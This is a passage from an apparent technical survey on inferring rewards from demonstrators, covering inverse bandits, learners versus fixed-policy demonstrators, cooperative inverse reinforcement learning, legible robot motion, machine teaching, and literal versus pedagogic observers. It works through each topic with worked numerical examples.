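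Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, cite the 2021 result as showing that a model of human irrationality can make reward inference better than it would be with perfectly rational behaviour, but do not test it again. Their own method instead discounts choices that seem biased. It infers a reward from people's choices between pairs of answers, uses a language model to estimate how likely each choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and lowers β for the suspect ones. This is a reasonable precaution when the observer does not know how the bias depends on the reward, but Chan and colleagues' observer always knew this.

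## What does a demonstrator who is still learning reveal, and what does it cost?

The demonstrators discussed so far knew their reward function and followed a fixed policy, but people often start out without knowing what they like. Someone new to a city tries several restaurants before settling on one. An observer who sees only the settled habit learns which restaurant is best, but not how much worse the others were. Seeing the earlier visits may reveal that too. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, asked whether an observer could determine the reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

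A fixed policy limits what its trajectories can reveal. This limit does not apply to a learner, because its choices also depend on the rewards it has received so far. Its trajectory can contain information about the reward function that its final policy does not.

### Bandits and regret

The simplest model of learning by trial and error is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. The demonstrator pulls one of K arms in each of T rounds. Arm i gives a random reward between 0 and 1 with mean μ_i. The demonstrator does not know the means and has to estimate them from the rewards it receives.

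If μ* is the highest mean, the *gap* of arm i is Δ_i = μ* − μ_i. The demonstrator's regret is what it loses on average by not pulling the best arm every time:

E[R_T] = Σ Δ_i E[n_i]

where n_i is the number of times it pulls arm i. For example, 460 pulls of an arm with a gap of 0.4 cost 184 points. Some regret is unavoidable, because the demonstrator can find the best arm only by trying the others. Under a low-regret algorithm, total regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Under the best algorithms it grows only as log T.

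### A lower bound on the observer's error

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, call the observer's task the inverse bandit problem. The observer sees which arm the demonstrator pulls in each round but not the rewards, and must estimate every arm's mean reward. Adding the same amount to every mean would not change the behaviour of any natural algorithm, so Guo et al. tell the observer the highest mean, μ*, but not which arm has it. The observer must then estimate how far each arm's mean falls below μ*. This is harder than ranking the arms, which the observer can do by counting pulls.

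They prove that, whatever algorithm the demonstrator uses and however the observer makes its estimate,

E|μ̂_i − μ_i| ≥ (1/16) min( 1, 1/√E[n_i] )

where μ̂_i is the observer's estimate. More exactly, for any bandit whose arms pay 0 or 1 with means between 1/4 and 3/4, there is a second, similar bandit, and the error is at least this large for one of the two.

The second bandit is a copy in which only the mean of arm i differs, by a small amount ε. Only pulls of arm i can help tell them apart, and each one adds at most (16/3)ε² nats to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two histories. If ε is about 0.31/√E[n_i], even the best test picks the wrong bandit at least a quarter of the time. An estimate cannot be close to both means, so its error for one of the bandits is at least ε/4, or about 0.077/√E[n_i]. Guo and colleagues round the constant down to 1/16.

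The proof also holds for an observer who sees all the rewards. A demonstrator who knew the reward could signal it through tiny deviations from the best policy that lose little reward, but a learner has to pull inferior arms to learn about the reward before it can reveal it.

With two arms, the bound gives a direct relation between information and cost. The regret is Δ times the number of pulls of the worse arm, so the error is at least of order

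√( Δ / E[R_T] )

To halve its error, the observer needs a demonstrator with four times the regret. This is a severe limit if the demonstrator learns efficiently. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) point out in *Learning from a Bandit Learner* that a standard algorithm pulls an inferior arm only about log T times in T rounds, so the error bound shrinks only as 1/√log T. Halving the bound requires quadrupling log T, which means increasing a thousand rounds to 10¹².

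### Estimating a gap from when the demonstrator drops an arm

An observer can come close to this bound if it knows the demonstrator's algorithm. The clearest case is *successive elimination*. The demonstrator pulls every remaining arm once, updates the average reward of each, and repeats. After n pulls of each arm, it treats its averages as accurate to within a confidence width

C(n) = √( 2 log T / n )

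It drops an arm for good once that arm's average is at least 2C(n) below the highest average.

Suppose there are two arms and 10,000 rounds, and the demonstrator stops pulling arm 2 after 460 pulls. The observer knows that the difference between the averages had just reached 2C(460) = 0.40, because otherwise the demonstrator would have dropped the arm earlier or kept it longer, so it estimates the gap as 0.40. If the demonstrator had dropped the arm after 1,842 pulls, the estimate would be 0.20, since the demonstrator takes longer to choose between arms that are closer together.

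The observer thus recovers the demonstrator's estimate of the gap almost exactly, and most of the remaining error comes from that estimate. With 460 rewards from each arm, the difference between the average rewards has a standard deviation of at most 0.033.

Guo and colleagues extend the method to the *upper confidence bound* algorithm, which always pulls the arm with the highest sum of average reward and confidence width. This demonstrator never stops trying any arm for good, but each time it switches from an inferior arm to the best one, the two arms' sums are nearly equal. The averages therefore differ by about as much as the widths, which the observer can compute from the numbers of pulls. For example, if the last such switch comes after 300 pulls of arm 2 and 9,000 of arm 1, the widths are 0.248 and 0.045, and the estimated gap is 0.20.

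For both algorithms, given enough rounds, they prove an upper bound of

E|μ̂_i − μ_i| ≤ C √( log( E[n_i] √K ) / E[n_i] )

where C here is a constant. Apart from the logarithm, this matches the lower bound. Hiding the rewards therefore costs the observer little, because the demonstrator's choices reveal almost as much about the gaps as the rewards themselves would.

The observer needs the exact formula for the confidence width. If it knows the formula only up to a constant factor, it can still find the gaps up to a common factor, and so tell, for instance, that one arm is twice as far below the best as another. The number of pulls alone is not enough, because in theory an efficient demonstrator pulls arm i about log T/Δ_i² times, up to a constant that can differ between arms. Guo and colleagues show that if the observer inverts this relation using the same constant for every arm, its error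 never shrinks, however long it watches.

### Paying for precision

A demonstrator can explore more by widening its confidence intervals. Guo and colleagues replace log T in the interval width with (T^α − 1)/α, which makes regret grow as T^α instead of log T. At T = 10,000 and α = 0.25, this raises the factor from 9.2 to 36. In the example with a gap of 0.4, the demonstrator drops the worse arm after about 1,800 pulls instead of 460. Its regret rises from 184 to 720, and the standard deviation of its estimate of the gap halves.

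Their simulations show the same relation. In one, a demonstrator using upper confidence bounds chooses between two arms whose rewards are normally distributed with means 1 and 1/2. Over 100 runs, the squared error falls faster with T when α is 0.25 than when it is 0.15. But when the error is plotted against regret on logarithmic scales, the two curves coincide, with a slope close to −1. Doubling the regret therefore roughly halves the squared error, as the theory predicts, and α affects the error only through the regret.

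In a simulation with four arms, the observer estimates the worst arm least accurately, because the demonstrator soon stops trying it. Another experiment treats ways of charging a battery as arms and the battery's lifetime as the reward, using distributions fitted to a mix of real and simulated data. Guo and colleagues plot the observer's lifetime estimates for three of the 20 charging methods, and all three improve as the observer sees more of the search. Engineers could apply this approach to old experiments for which only the choices were recorded, if they know which algorithm made those choices.

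### Regret alone is not enough

High regret does not guarantee that the observer learns anything about the gaps. Guo and colleagues give the example of *explore-then-commit*, a low-regret algorithm in which the demonstrator pulls arms at random for about T^(2/3) rounds and then always pulls the arm with the highest average reward. Only the final choice of arm depends on the rewards, so with two arms the whole sequence carries at most 1 bit about them, however long the exploration lasts. With successive elimination, the rewards determine how long the demonstrator explores, so the observer can learn the size of the gap from the length of exploration.

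The demonstrator from Abdel Sadek and colleagues that always takes the same action also has low regret, but it reveals only that no other action is better. That is enough for an observer that only wants to act well, because the observer can copy the learner's previous action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer then loses at most one point more than the learner.

Their guarantee for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators also covers a learner whose estimates of the rewards approach the truth. The observer's error then has two parts, one from inferring the learner's estimates and one from the learner's mistakes about the reward. If the learner improves fast enough, both shrink roughly as 1/√T. The trade-off still holds, because a learner with a fixed β keeps choosing inferior actions. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to T, and Guo and colleagues' bound allows an error of 1/√T at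 that level of regret.

In economics, regret can instead make inference harder. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) considers an analyst who infers what a bidder thinks an item is worth. The analyst knows what every alternative bid would have won and cost, but does not rely on knowing how the bidder learns. The more regret the bidder may have had, the more values are consistent with its bids. Regret helps Guo and colleagues' observer because that observer knows the rule that produces the exploration, whereas this analyst treats regret as unexplained error.

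### Demonstrators who choose at random

People often vary their choices at random, and the estimators for successive elimination and upper confidence bounds do not cover this. One random strategy is *Thompson sampling*, which pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the rewards so far. Petriconi and colleagues study demonstrators who use Thompson sampling or algorithms that approximate it. They try to recover what the demonstrator currently believes about the gaps, which may differ from the true gaps.

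In their reference model, the probability of pulling arm i is

q_i = v( (m_i − κ) / s_i )

Here m_i is the demonstrator's estimate of the arm's mean and s_i is its uncertainty about that estimate. The function v rises from 0 to 1, and κ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer can compute s_i if it knows the demonstrator's prior uncertainty and how noisy the rewards are, because s_i otherwise depends only on which arms the demonstrator has pulled. If the observer also knows the probabilities, it can invert v. The unknown κ cancels when the observer subtracts one arm's estimate from another's, leaving the gap between the two estimates.

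The inversion becomes unreliable once the demonstrator almost always pulls the same arm. Suppose there are two arms, s is 0.1 for both, and v is the cumulative normal distribution. If the demonstrator pulls the better arm 70% of the time, it believes the gap is 0.105, and an error of half a percentage point in the observed frequency changes this estimate by 0.003. If it pulls that arm 99% of the time, the implied gap is 0.465, and the same error can change the estimate by 0.05. Petriconi and colleagues therefore estimate gaps only in rounds where both arms still have a reasonable chance of being pulled.

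The observer also needs the probabilities, which are hard to estimate from a single pull. One solution is for the demonstrator to update its beliefs only between batches of pulls, so that the observer can estimate the probabilities by counting choices within each batch. Petriconi and colleagues simulate batches of 500 to 2,000 pulls over 20,000 rounds. Larger batches make the estimates more accurate but slow the demonstrator's learning.

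### Learning to act in a sequence of states

Outside bandits, the observer can also learn about the reward from how the demonstrator's policy changes. Suppose that in the one-cell grid the demonstrator steps up with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)), starts at w = 0, and repeatedly adjusts w in the direction that raises its average reward fastest. The first adjustment is the learning rate times (θ₁ − θ₂)/4. With a learning rate of 1, w rises by 0.25 if the rewards are (2, 1) and by 0.75 if they are (4, 1). The first adjustment therefore distinguishes the two reward pairs, which the final policy would not do because the demonstrator ends up stepping up almost every time under both.

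Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, apply this idea to rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Each change in the policy is then a linear function of the unknown weights, so the observer can estimate the weights by least squares. Jacq and colleagues introduced the problem in 2019 and assumed that each policy improves on the last. Ramponi and colleagues drop that assumption because people who are learning sometimes get worse.

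In practice, the observer has to estimate each successive policy from a limited number of trajectories. Ramponi and colleagues prove that the resulting error shrinks as the observer sees more trajectories of each policy, but that watching more learning steps removes only part of it. As with β, only the product of the learning rate and the reward affects the policy, so the observer cannot separate the two. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the observer knows the learning rate.

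### Comparing learners with fixed policies

None of these results shows whether a learner reveals more than a demonstrator who already knows the reward. Harry Giles and Lawrence Chan test this in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*. Their learner starts with all action values at zero, chooses Boltzmann-rationally from its current values and updates them after each trajectory. The observer sees states and actions, and runs one simulated learner for each candidate reward. For each candidate, the observer computes the rewards it would have given on the observed trajectory, uses them to update the simulated learner, and checks how well that learner predicts the next trajectory.

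The earlier example of the demonstrator who prefers either apples or bananas shows why this can work. Its first choice reveals nothing, because it has not yet tried either action. If it then gets a fruit it likes, it tends to repeat the action, and otherwise it tends to switch. Suppose that the preferred fruit is worth 1 point and the other −1, that β = 1, and that the learner values an action at the reward it just gave. Two choices then carry the following information:

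| Chance that the action gives the wrong fruit | Fixed policy (bits) | Learner (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 |

The learner reacts to the fruit it received, so the reliability of its actions makes no difference. But the observer has to see the fruit too. If it saw only the choices, it would learn nothing from either demonstrator when the chance is 0.5.

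Giles and Chan also build a problem with four states and three actions in which the four candidate rewards differ only by a term of the form γh(s′) − h(s), so a stationary Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals nothing about which one is true. If the demonstrator is instead still learning, with β = 5, the posterior probability of the true reward approaches 1 within 500 trajectories.

The disguise lowers the value of every action in a state by the same h(s), which does not change the choices of someone who knows all the values. A learner's early choices do depend on h, because it compares actions it has tried, whose estimates include the shift, with actions it has not tried, whose estimates are still zero. To learn about the reward from these choices, the observer must know the learner's starting estimates. If they were already lower by h(s) in each state, a learner who updates its values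 step by step would behave exactly as it would without the disguise, and the observer could not tell the two rewards apart.

A demonstrator who is still learning is not always more informative than a stationary one. In a five-by-five grid with 25 possible reward pairs, the learner can be more informative at β = 2, but the stationary demonstrator is more informative at β = 10. In random problems with three to six states and 16 possible rewards, a single trajectory from the learner reveals less than one from the stationary demonstrator, but 200 trajectories together reveal more. Giles and Chan explain that the stationary demonstrator repeatedly shows what a near-optimal trajectory looks like, while the learner reacts to many different experiences. In most cases the learner is ahead within about 30 trajectories. Giles and Chan do not measure how much return the learner loses in exchange for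 the extra information.

The observer also has to know that the demonstrator is learning. In the grid at β = 2, an observer who wrongly assumes a fixed policy gives the true reward a posterior probability barely above the 4% prior after 181 trajectories. It is about as bad to assume that a demonstrator with a fixed policy is learning. Getting the details of learning wrong does less harm. In one test, learners differ in a parameter λ, between 0 and 1, that sets how much they rely on the rewards that followed an action rather than on their current estimates. When the true λ is 0.5, the observer gives the true reward a posterior probability of at least 20% for any assumed λ up to 0.8.

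Giles and Chan take this as support for letting people practise before recording them. That is sensible if the observer can only model a fixed policy, but it discards the behaviour that an observer with a good model of learning could gain most from.

### Helping someone who is still learning

A demonstrator's regret matters less if someone else can prevent it. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), a person suggests an arm in each round and a robot decides which arm to pull. The person sees the reward, while the robot sees only the suggestions.

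In this setting, a person who learns badly alone can be easy to help. Under *win-stay-lose-shift*, the person suggests the same arm again after a reward of 1 and a different arm after a reward of 0. Alone, this person keeps returning to inferior arms forever, so regret grows in proportion to T. But the robot can infer the last reward from each suggestion, so it can follow the best possible bandit algorithm as if it had seen the rewards itself. With four arms and 50 rounds, a trained robot reduced the regret to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner.

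Without a robot, the demonstrator has to give up a lot of reward to reveal the same information. Suppose that two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Over 10,000 rounds, a win-stay-lose-shift demonstrator pulls the worse arm about 4,000 times and loses about 800 points relative to always pulling the better arm. An observer can infer every reward from the demonstrator's choices and estimate the gap between the two probabilities with a standard error of about 0.010. A demonstrator using successive elimination loses only about 370 points, but the observer's standard error rises to 0.016.

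The robot cannot do well without information from the person. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for the robot to pick a wrong arm with probability at most f, the person's suggestions must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits about which of the N arms is best. For four arms and an error rate of 10%, the minimum is 0.8 bits. Across 12 learning strategies, regret under assistance tended to be lower when the first five suggestions carried more information (correlation −0.82). Many of the 12 are variants of the same two algorithms, so this is weaker evidence than 12 unrelated strategies would provide.

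A better learner can be as informative as a worse one. After five choices, the observer's log posterior density at the true reward averaged 0.95 for win-stay-lose-shift, 0.94 for the near-optimal Gittins index strategy, and only 0.02 for Thompson sampling. The prior scores 0 on this measure. A demonstrator who already knew the rewards and occasionally chose at random scored 1.55, more than any learner. With only five choices, a learner uses most of them to find out what the informed demonstrator already knows.

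The advantage of win-stay-lose-shift also depends on the robot being able to overrule the person. When the two take turns, each of the person's choices takes effect, so a choice that is useful only for informing the robot reduces the reward. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the strategy less attractive when the person and robot took turns.

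## How should a demonstrator trade return against teaching?

Giving up reward to be better understood is worthwhile for a demonstrator only if the observer later gains more reward than the demonstrator lost. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this tradeoff as a game called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a human demonstrator knows θ and a robot observer does not. Each sees what the other does, and both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Neither is rewarded for information itself, so teaching benefits the human only by helping the robot gain more reward for both of them.

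Finding the best pair of policies for two players with private information is usually extremely hard. In this game θ is the only private information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the problem reduces to planning for a single agent with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. They also show that the observer can play optimally while remembering only its posterior over θ from the past. The result assumes that the two players can agree on their policies before the demonstrator learns θ, but a person and a newly bought robot have made no such agreement.

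### Paperclips and staples

In their example, each player moves once. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The demonstrator first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The observer then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Because the reward is linear in θ, the observer's expected reward depends only on its posterior mean for θ, so it should act as if θ equalled that mean.

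An expert who ignores the observer makes two of whichever item is worth more. If the observer sees two staples, it learns that θ is below 0.5. Its posterior mean for θ is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 67.5 on average.

This works badly when the two items are worth almost the same. Suppose θ = 0.49. The expert makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the observer responds with 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the demonstrator makes one of each instead, it earns 1, and the observer responds with 50 of each, worth 50. The total is then 51, which is 4.08 higher, even though the demonstrator earns 0.02 less.

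Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51 whatever θ is. The demonstrator should switch between them where these totals are equal, at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the demonstrator should make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92.

| Makes one of each when θ is | Bits about θ | Demonstrator's return | Observer's return | Joint return |
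|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.5 (expert) | 1 | 1.5 | 67.5 | 69 |
| from 41/92 to 51/92 | 1.387 | 1.494 | 67.78 | 69.27 |
| from 1/3 to 2/3 | 1.585 | 1.444 | 66.67 | 68.11 |

The demonstrator that divides the range into equal thirds reveals the most about θ, but it has the lowest joint return. Most of the loss comes from the observer's response rather than the demonstrator's own sacrifice, which is only 0.056. At θ = 0.35, for example, the demonstrator makes one of each, and the observer responds with 50 of each when 90 staples would have been worth 58.5. The observer learns more about θ overall, but less about the differences in θ that affect which response is best.

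How much the demonstrator should teach depends on how much return is at stake in the demonstration itself. If the demonstrator had to make either 100 items of one kind or 50 of each, instead of two of one kind or one of each, it should make equal numbers only when θ is between 0.474 and 0.526. This range is about half as wide as the range for the smaller demonstration.

In this game, the expert already does nearly as well as possible. Teaching raises the joint return by only 0.4%, because θ is rarely close enough to 0.5 for the expert's action to mislead the observer. The demonstrator can get this gain without any prior agreement with the observer. An observer that expects an expert and sees one of each will conclude that θ is exactly 0.5. This is almost always slightly wrong, but the observer still makes 50 of each, as the demonstrator intended.

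### Instructive demonstrations

Larger problems need an approximation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider rewards that are weighted sums of features and an observer that looks for weights whose expected features match the ones it saw. If φ(ξ) lists the features accumulated along trajectory ξ, and φ_θ lists those that the observer would expect under the true weights, the demonstrator chooses the trajectory that maximizes

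φ(ξ)·θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(ξ)‖²

The first term is the demonstrator's return. The second penalizes trajectories that would mislead the observer, and η sets the weight of that penalty.

Suppose a grid has two rewarding areas, worth 1 and 0.8 per step, and the observer expects a demonstrator with these rewards to spend 5 steps in the first and 4 in the second. The demonstrator can spend 10 steps in the first area, for a return of 10 and a squared difference from the expected step counts of 5² + 4² = 41. Or it can spend 5 steps in the first area, 2 travelling and 3 in the second, for a return of 7.4 and a squared difference of 1. It should visit both areas if η, the weight on the squared difference, is above 0.065.

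Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions and either 3 or 10 features. In their illustrated example, the expert goes straight to the highest reward and stays there, so the observer learns little about anything else, while the instructive demonstrator visits both areas of high reward. Across the 500 reward functions, instructive demonstrations gave the observer lower regret and a more accurate estimate of the reward. The regret covers only the period when the observer acts alone, so the results do not measure how much reward the demonstrator lost while teaching.

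A second experiment varied how close to optimal the observer expected the demonstrator to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate level. An observer that expects random behaviour learns nothing from the demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, the demonstrator cannot help it tell apart rewards that share an optimal trajectory. The demonstrator in this experiment deviates from the best path on purpose, and an observer that allows for some noise can treat the deviation as evidence about the reward.

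### How people show a task

People do change their behaviour when they want to be understood. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, compare people who simply do a task with people who show it to someone else. In their model, an observer first assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and computes the posterior P(θ | ξ) for each possible trajectory. A demonstrator who is showing then chooses a trajectory with probability

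P_show(ξ | θ) = P(θ | ξ)^α / Σ_ξ′ P(θ | ξ′)^α

At α = 0 the demonstrator chooses a trajectory at random, and as α grows it becomes more and more likely to choose the one that makes the observer most confident of the true reward. Since P(θ | ξ)^α equals exp(α log P(θ | ξ)), this is again a Boltzmann-rational choice, with α in place of β and the negative of the observer's log loss as the trajectory's value.

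Suppose a demonstrator starts midway between two goals, X ahead to the left and Y ahead to the right. It can reach X by going left and then up, or up and then left. Someone who is just heading for X takes each route 47.5% of the time. Someone heading for Y reaches X by mistake 5% of the time, 4% by going up first and 1% by going left first. The observer therefore assigns X a probability of 0.922 after seeing the up-first route and 0.979 after seeing the left-first route. With α = 1, a demonstrator trying to show that the goal is X is only 6% more likely to go left first than up first, but with α = 20 it is 3.3 times as likely.

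In the first experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online to move around a grid with three possible goals. The "doing" group earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and the "showing" group earned one based on how well a partner did after watching them. For two of the goals, some routes ruled out the alternatives better than others. The showing group took these more informative routes on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the doing group. The showing group also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model did not predict. The information from the routes and swerves was largely redundant, because entering a goal already identified it.

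In the second experiment, with another 60 people, there was more to teach because orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, giving eight possible reward functions. People who were showing walked over a greater variety of safe coloured tiles and often looped back over them, revisiting 1.38 states on average compared with 0.10 for people who were doing. The model of showing fitted their behaviour better than a standard planning model did, even when the standard model allowed for noise in people's behaviour.

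Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of demonstrations to a standard algorithm that searches for the reward weights under which the observed behaviour is most probable. The algorithm does not account for any intent to teach, but overall it recovered the true weights better from people who were showing.

These people gave up almost no reward to teach. The two groups in the second experiment did not differ detectably in the points they won, since extra steps on safe tiles were free. Like Strouse and colleagues' demonstrators, they taught by choosing among options with equal return. The experiments therefore show that people teach when they lose little reward by it, but not how much reward they would give up to do so.

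The formula for showing does not include the demonstrator's return either, except that the model leaves out trajectories that would be very unlikely for someone doing the task. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, later gave the demonstrator two kinds of goals, one about the environment and one about the observer's beliefs. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use a simple version of this idea, in which the demonstrator receives at every step

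r + κ × (increase in the observer's probability of the true reward)

Without discounting, the increases add up to the total change in that probability. If there are eight equally likely rewards and κ is 10, removing all doubt is worth 10 × (1 − 1/8) = 8.75 points, so the demonstrator would give up at most that much return to do it. The researcher has to choose κ or fit it to data, whereas in the cooperative game the value of information follows from what the observer will do with it.

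### Legible motion

In robotics, the robot is often the demonstrator, and a person nearby has to work out what it is reaching for. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) calls a motion *predictable* if it is what people would expect once they know the goal, and *legible* if it lets them infer the goal quickly. The paper assumes that people expect the robot to be efficient, so the most predictable motion is the one with the lowest cost.

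Let V_G(x) be the lowest cost of getting from point x to goal G. After the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, the model gives the probability of each goal as

P(G | path to Q) ∝ P(G) exp( V_G(S) − V_G(Q) )

The cost of the path so far cancels because it is the same for every goal. A motion's legibility is the probability of the true goal averaged along the path, with more weight on the early part.

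Suppose a robot has two possible goals four units ahead, one a unit to the left and the other a unit to the right, and its return is minus the distance it travels. If it heads straight for the right-hand goal, an observer gives that goal a probability of only 0.61 when the robot is halfway there. If it instead passes half a unit to the right of that halfway point, the probability there rises to 0.70 and the whole path is 2.7% longer. Passing another unit further right raises the probability by about as much again, to 0.80, but makes the path 23% longer than the straight one.

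Exaggeration does not always help. When three goals are side by side, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because a detour to either side would suggest the goal on that side.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested these ideas with 432 people online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human. Viewers stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal, and earlier correct answers scored higher. The average score was 6.75 for legible motions and 5.73 for predictable ones. Other viewers rated how well each motion matched what they had expected. The predictable motions matched better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. In a follow-up, five people each imagined a different reach for HERB and gave a different reason, such as the robot's hand being too big to pass the other object. So which motion an observer considers efficient depends on what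 they believe about the demonstrator's body.

The model also allows too much exaggeration. With the cost function in *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), the robot can keep increasing its legibility score by bending its path further, but real viewers start to think that it is broken or doing something else. The paper therefore limits the cost of the path. In its user studies, legibility improved within this limit, but beyond it people became significantly less confident about what the robot intended.

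A legible motion reveals the goal sooner than a predictable one, but not necessarily more about it, because both motions end at the goal. Revealing it sooner matters when two parties work side by side. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person and a robot control a motion together, and the robot moves in a way that shows which goal it has inferred. This reduced people's effort by 27% in a study with a physical robot and by 47% in a simulation study. The paper's explanation is that people recognized a correct guess sooner and let the robot take over. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) finds that the effects of legible motion in a hallway depend on whether the person is distracted and on how the robot's intent is represented, for example as its destination or as the side on which it will pass.

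### Choosing what to demonstrate

A demonstrator can also teach while always acting optimally, if it can choose the situations in which the observer sees it act. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) looks for the smallest set of optimal demonstrations from which an observer can learn to act as well as the demonstrator.

Each optimal action rules out some reward weights. If μ(s, a) lists the discounted features that the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in state s and then following its policy, seeing a in state s tells the observer that

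θ·( μ(s, a) − μ(s, b) ) ≥ 0

for every alternative action b. Together, all such inequalities define the set of weights under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. Many are redundant. Brown and Niekum's algorithm removes the redundant ones, generates optimal trajectories from every starting state, and repeatedly picks the trajectory that supplies the most inequalities still missing.

The starting state can greatly affect how much a demonstration reveals about the reward. In one of their examples, a six-cell grid has white cells and a grey cell with a lower reward. A demonstration from one starting cell doesn't rule out that white and grey are equally bad. From the top right cell, the demonstrator detours around the grey cell, and this demonstration supplies every inequality that the full policy would.

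An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes measures the observer's uncertainty as the volume of the set of weights that remain possible. This fails when two actions are tied. An observer who sees both in the same state learns that their values are exactly equal. Infinitely many weights can satisfy that equation, but their set has zero volume, so the method stops too early. On 20 random nine-by-nine grids, at its most accurate setting, it chose 8.5 state-action pairs on average and took nearly three hours per grid, and the observer's resulting policy took a wrong action in 18.6% of states. Brown and Niekum's algorithm chose 17.2 pairs on average and took about a second per grid, and the resulting policy was wrong in 0.7% of states.

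Their demonstrator chooses all its demonstrations in advance. In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) let a demonstrator look at the observer's current policy before choosing each demonstration. In a simulated driving task, the observer learned much faster this way than from randomly chosen demonstrations, even when the demonstrator had only a rough estimate of the observer's policy and did not know how the observer learned.

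None of these demonstrators loses any reward by teaching, but they can reveal no more than optimal behaviour does.

### Should the observer assume that it is being taught?

An observer that knows the demonstrator is teaching can learn from what the demonstrator chose not to show. Brown and Niekum's observer favours rewards under which the demonstrations look both optimal and well chosen, since a good teacher with another reward would have shown something else. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, it learned faster than a standard Bayesian observer. But the demonstrations came from the same teaching algorithm that the observer assumed, and people may not teach that way.

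Milli and Dragan ask what happens if an observer's assumption about the demonstrator is wrong. They call a demonstrator *literal* if it just pursues its reward, and an observer literal if it assumes such a demonstrator. A *pedagogic* demonstrator chooses actions to inform a literal observer, and a pedagogic observer assumes that the demonstrator is doing this.

In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal demonstrator chooses either surface half the time, while a pedagogic one always walks on the grass to make the point. If grass is not allowed, both use the pavement. Suppose the two cases are equally likely and the observer sees the demonstrator on the pavement. A literal observer gives a probability of 1/3 that grass is allowed, and a pedagogic observer gives a probability of zero. The expected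 log losses are:

| Demonstrator | Observer | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| pedagogic | pedagogic | 0 |
| pedagogic | literal | 0.29 |
| literal | literal | 0.69 |
| literal | pedagogic | infinite |

The last combination is so bad because a quarter of the time grass is allowed, the literal demonstrator happens to take the pavement, and the pedagogic observer is certain of the wrong answer.

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in every game where both players receive the same payoff, although some of the payoffs can be equal. The proof takes three steps:

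- With a pedagogic demonstrator, the pedagogic observer does at least as well as the literal one, because it responds optimally to that demonstrator.
- With a literal observer, the pedagogic demonstrator does at least as well as the literal one, because it adapted its behaviour to that observer.
- With a literal demonstrator, the literal observer does at least as well as the pedagogic one, because its model of the demonstrator is correct.

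The observer is therefore safer missing some teaching than seeing teaching that isn't there. In the paperclip game the choice makes no difference, because both observers respond to each action in the same way.

Milli and Dragan tested the result on data from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. As predicted, the pedagogic observer with literal people did worse than the literal observer with people who were teaching. But even with people who were teaching, the pedagogic observer did slightly worse than the literal one, although the difference was not statistically significant. The theory does not predict this, since a correct pedagogic model should help.

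People are probably not consistent teachers. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who were teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 30% of the teachers acted literally, the pedagogic observer's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%. This was still higher than the literal observer's accuracy, so people must also depart from the model in some other way.

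A more accurate model of people may not solve the problem, because it can predict well by capturing features of behaviour that reveal little about the reward. A mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' behaviour far better than either alone, but it did not help the observer infer the reward. Milli and Dragan construct a case with nine observations in which one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another does. Yet applying Bayes' rule gives the true parameters a joint probability of 0.125 with the better predictor and 0.148 with the worse one. (The paper writes the second figure as (1/3)(2/3)³, but the exponent should be 2.)

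### Telling people what to teach

Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that are easier for people to teach, instead of robots that make stronger assumptions about their teachers. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) try one way of doing this in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, where the robot names the part of the reward it is unsure about.

Their example is a person who guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it. Merker and colleagues model this by giving each feature its own β:

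P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp( Σ β_i θ_i φ_i(ξ) )

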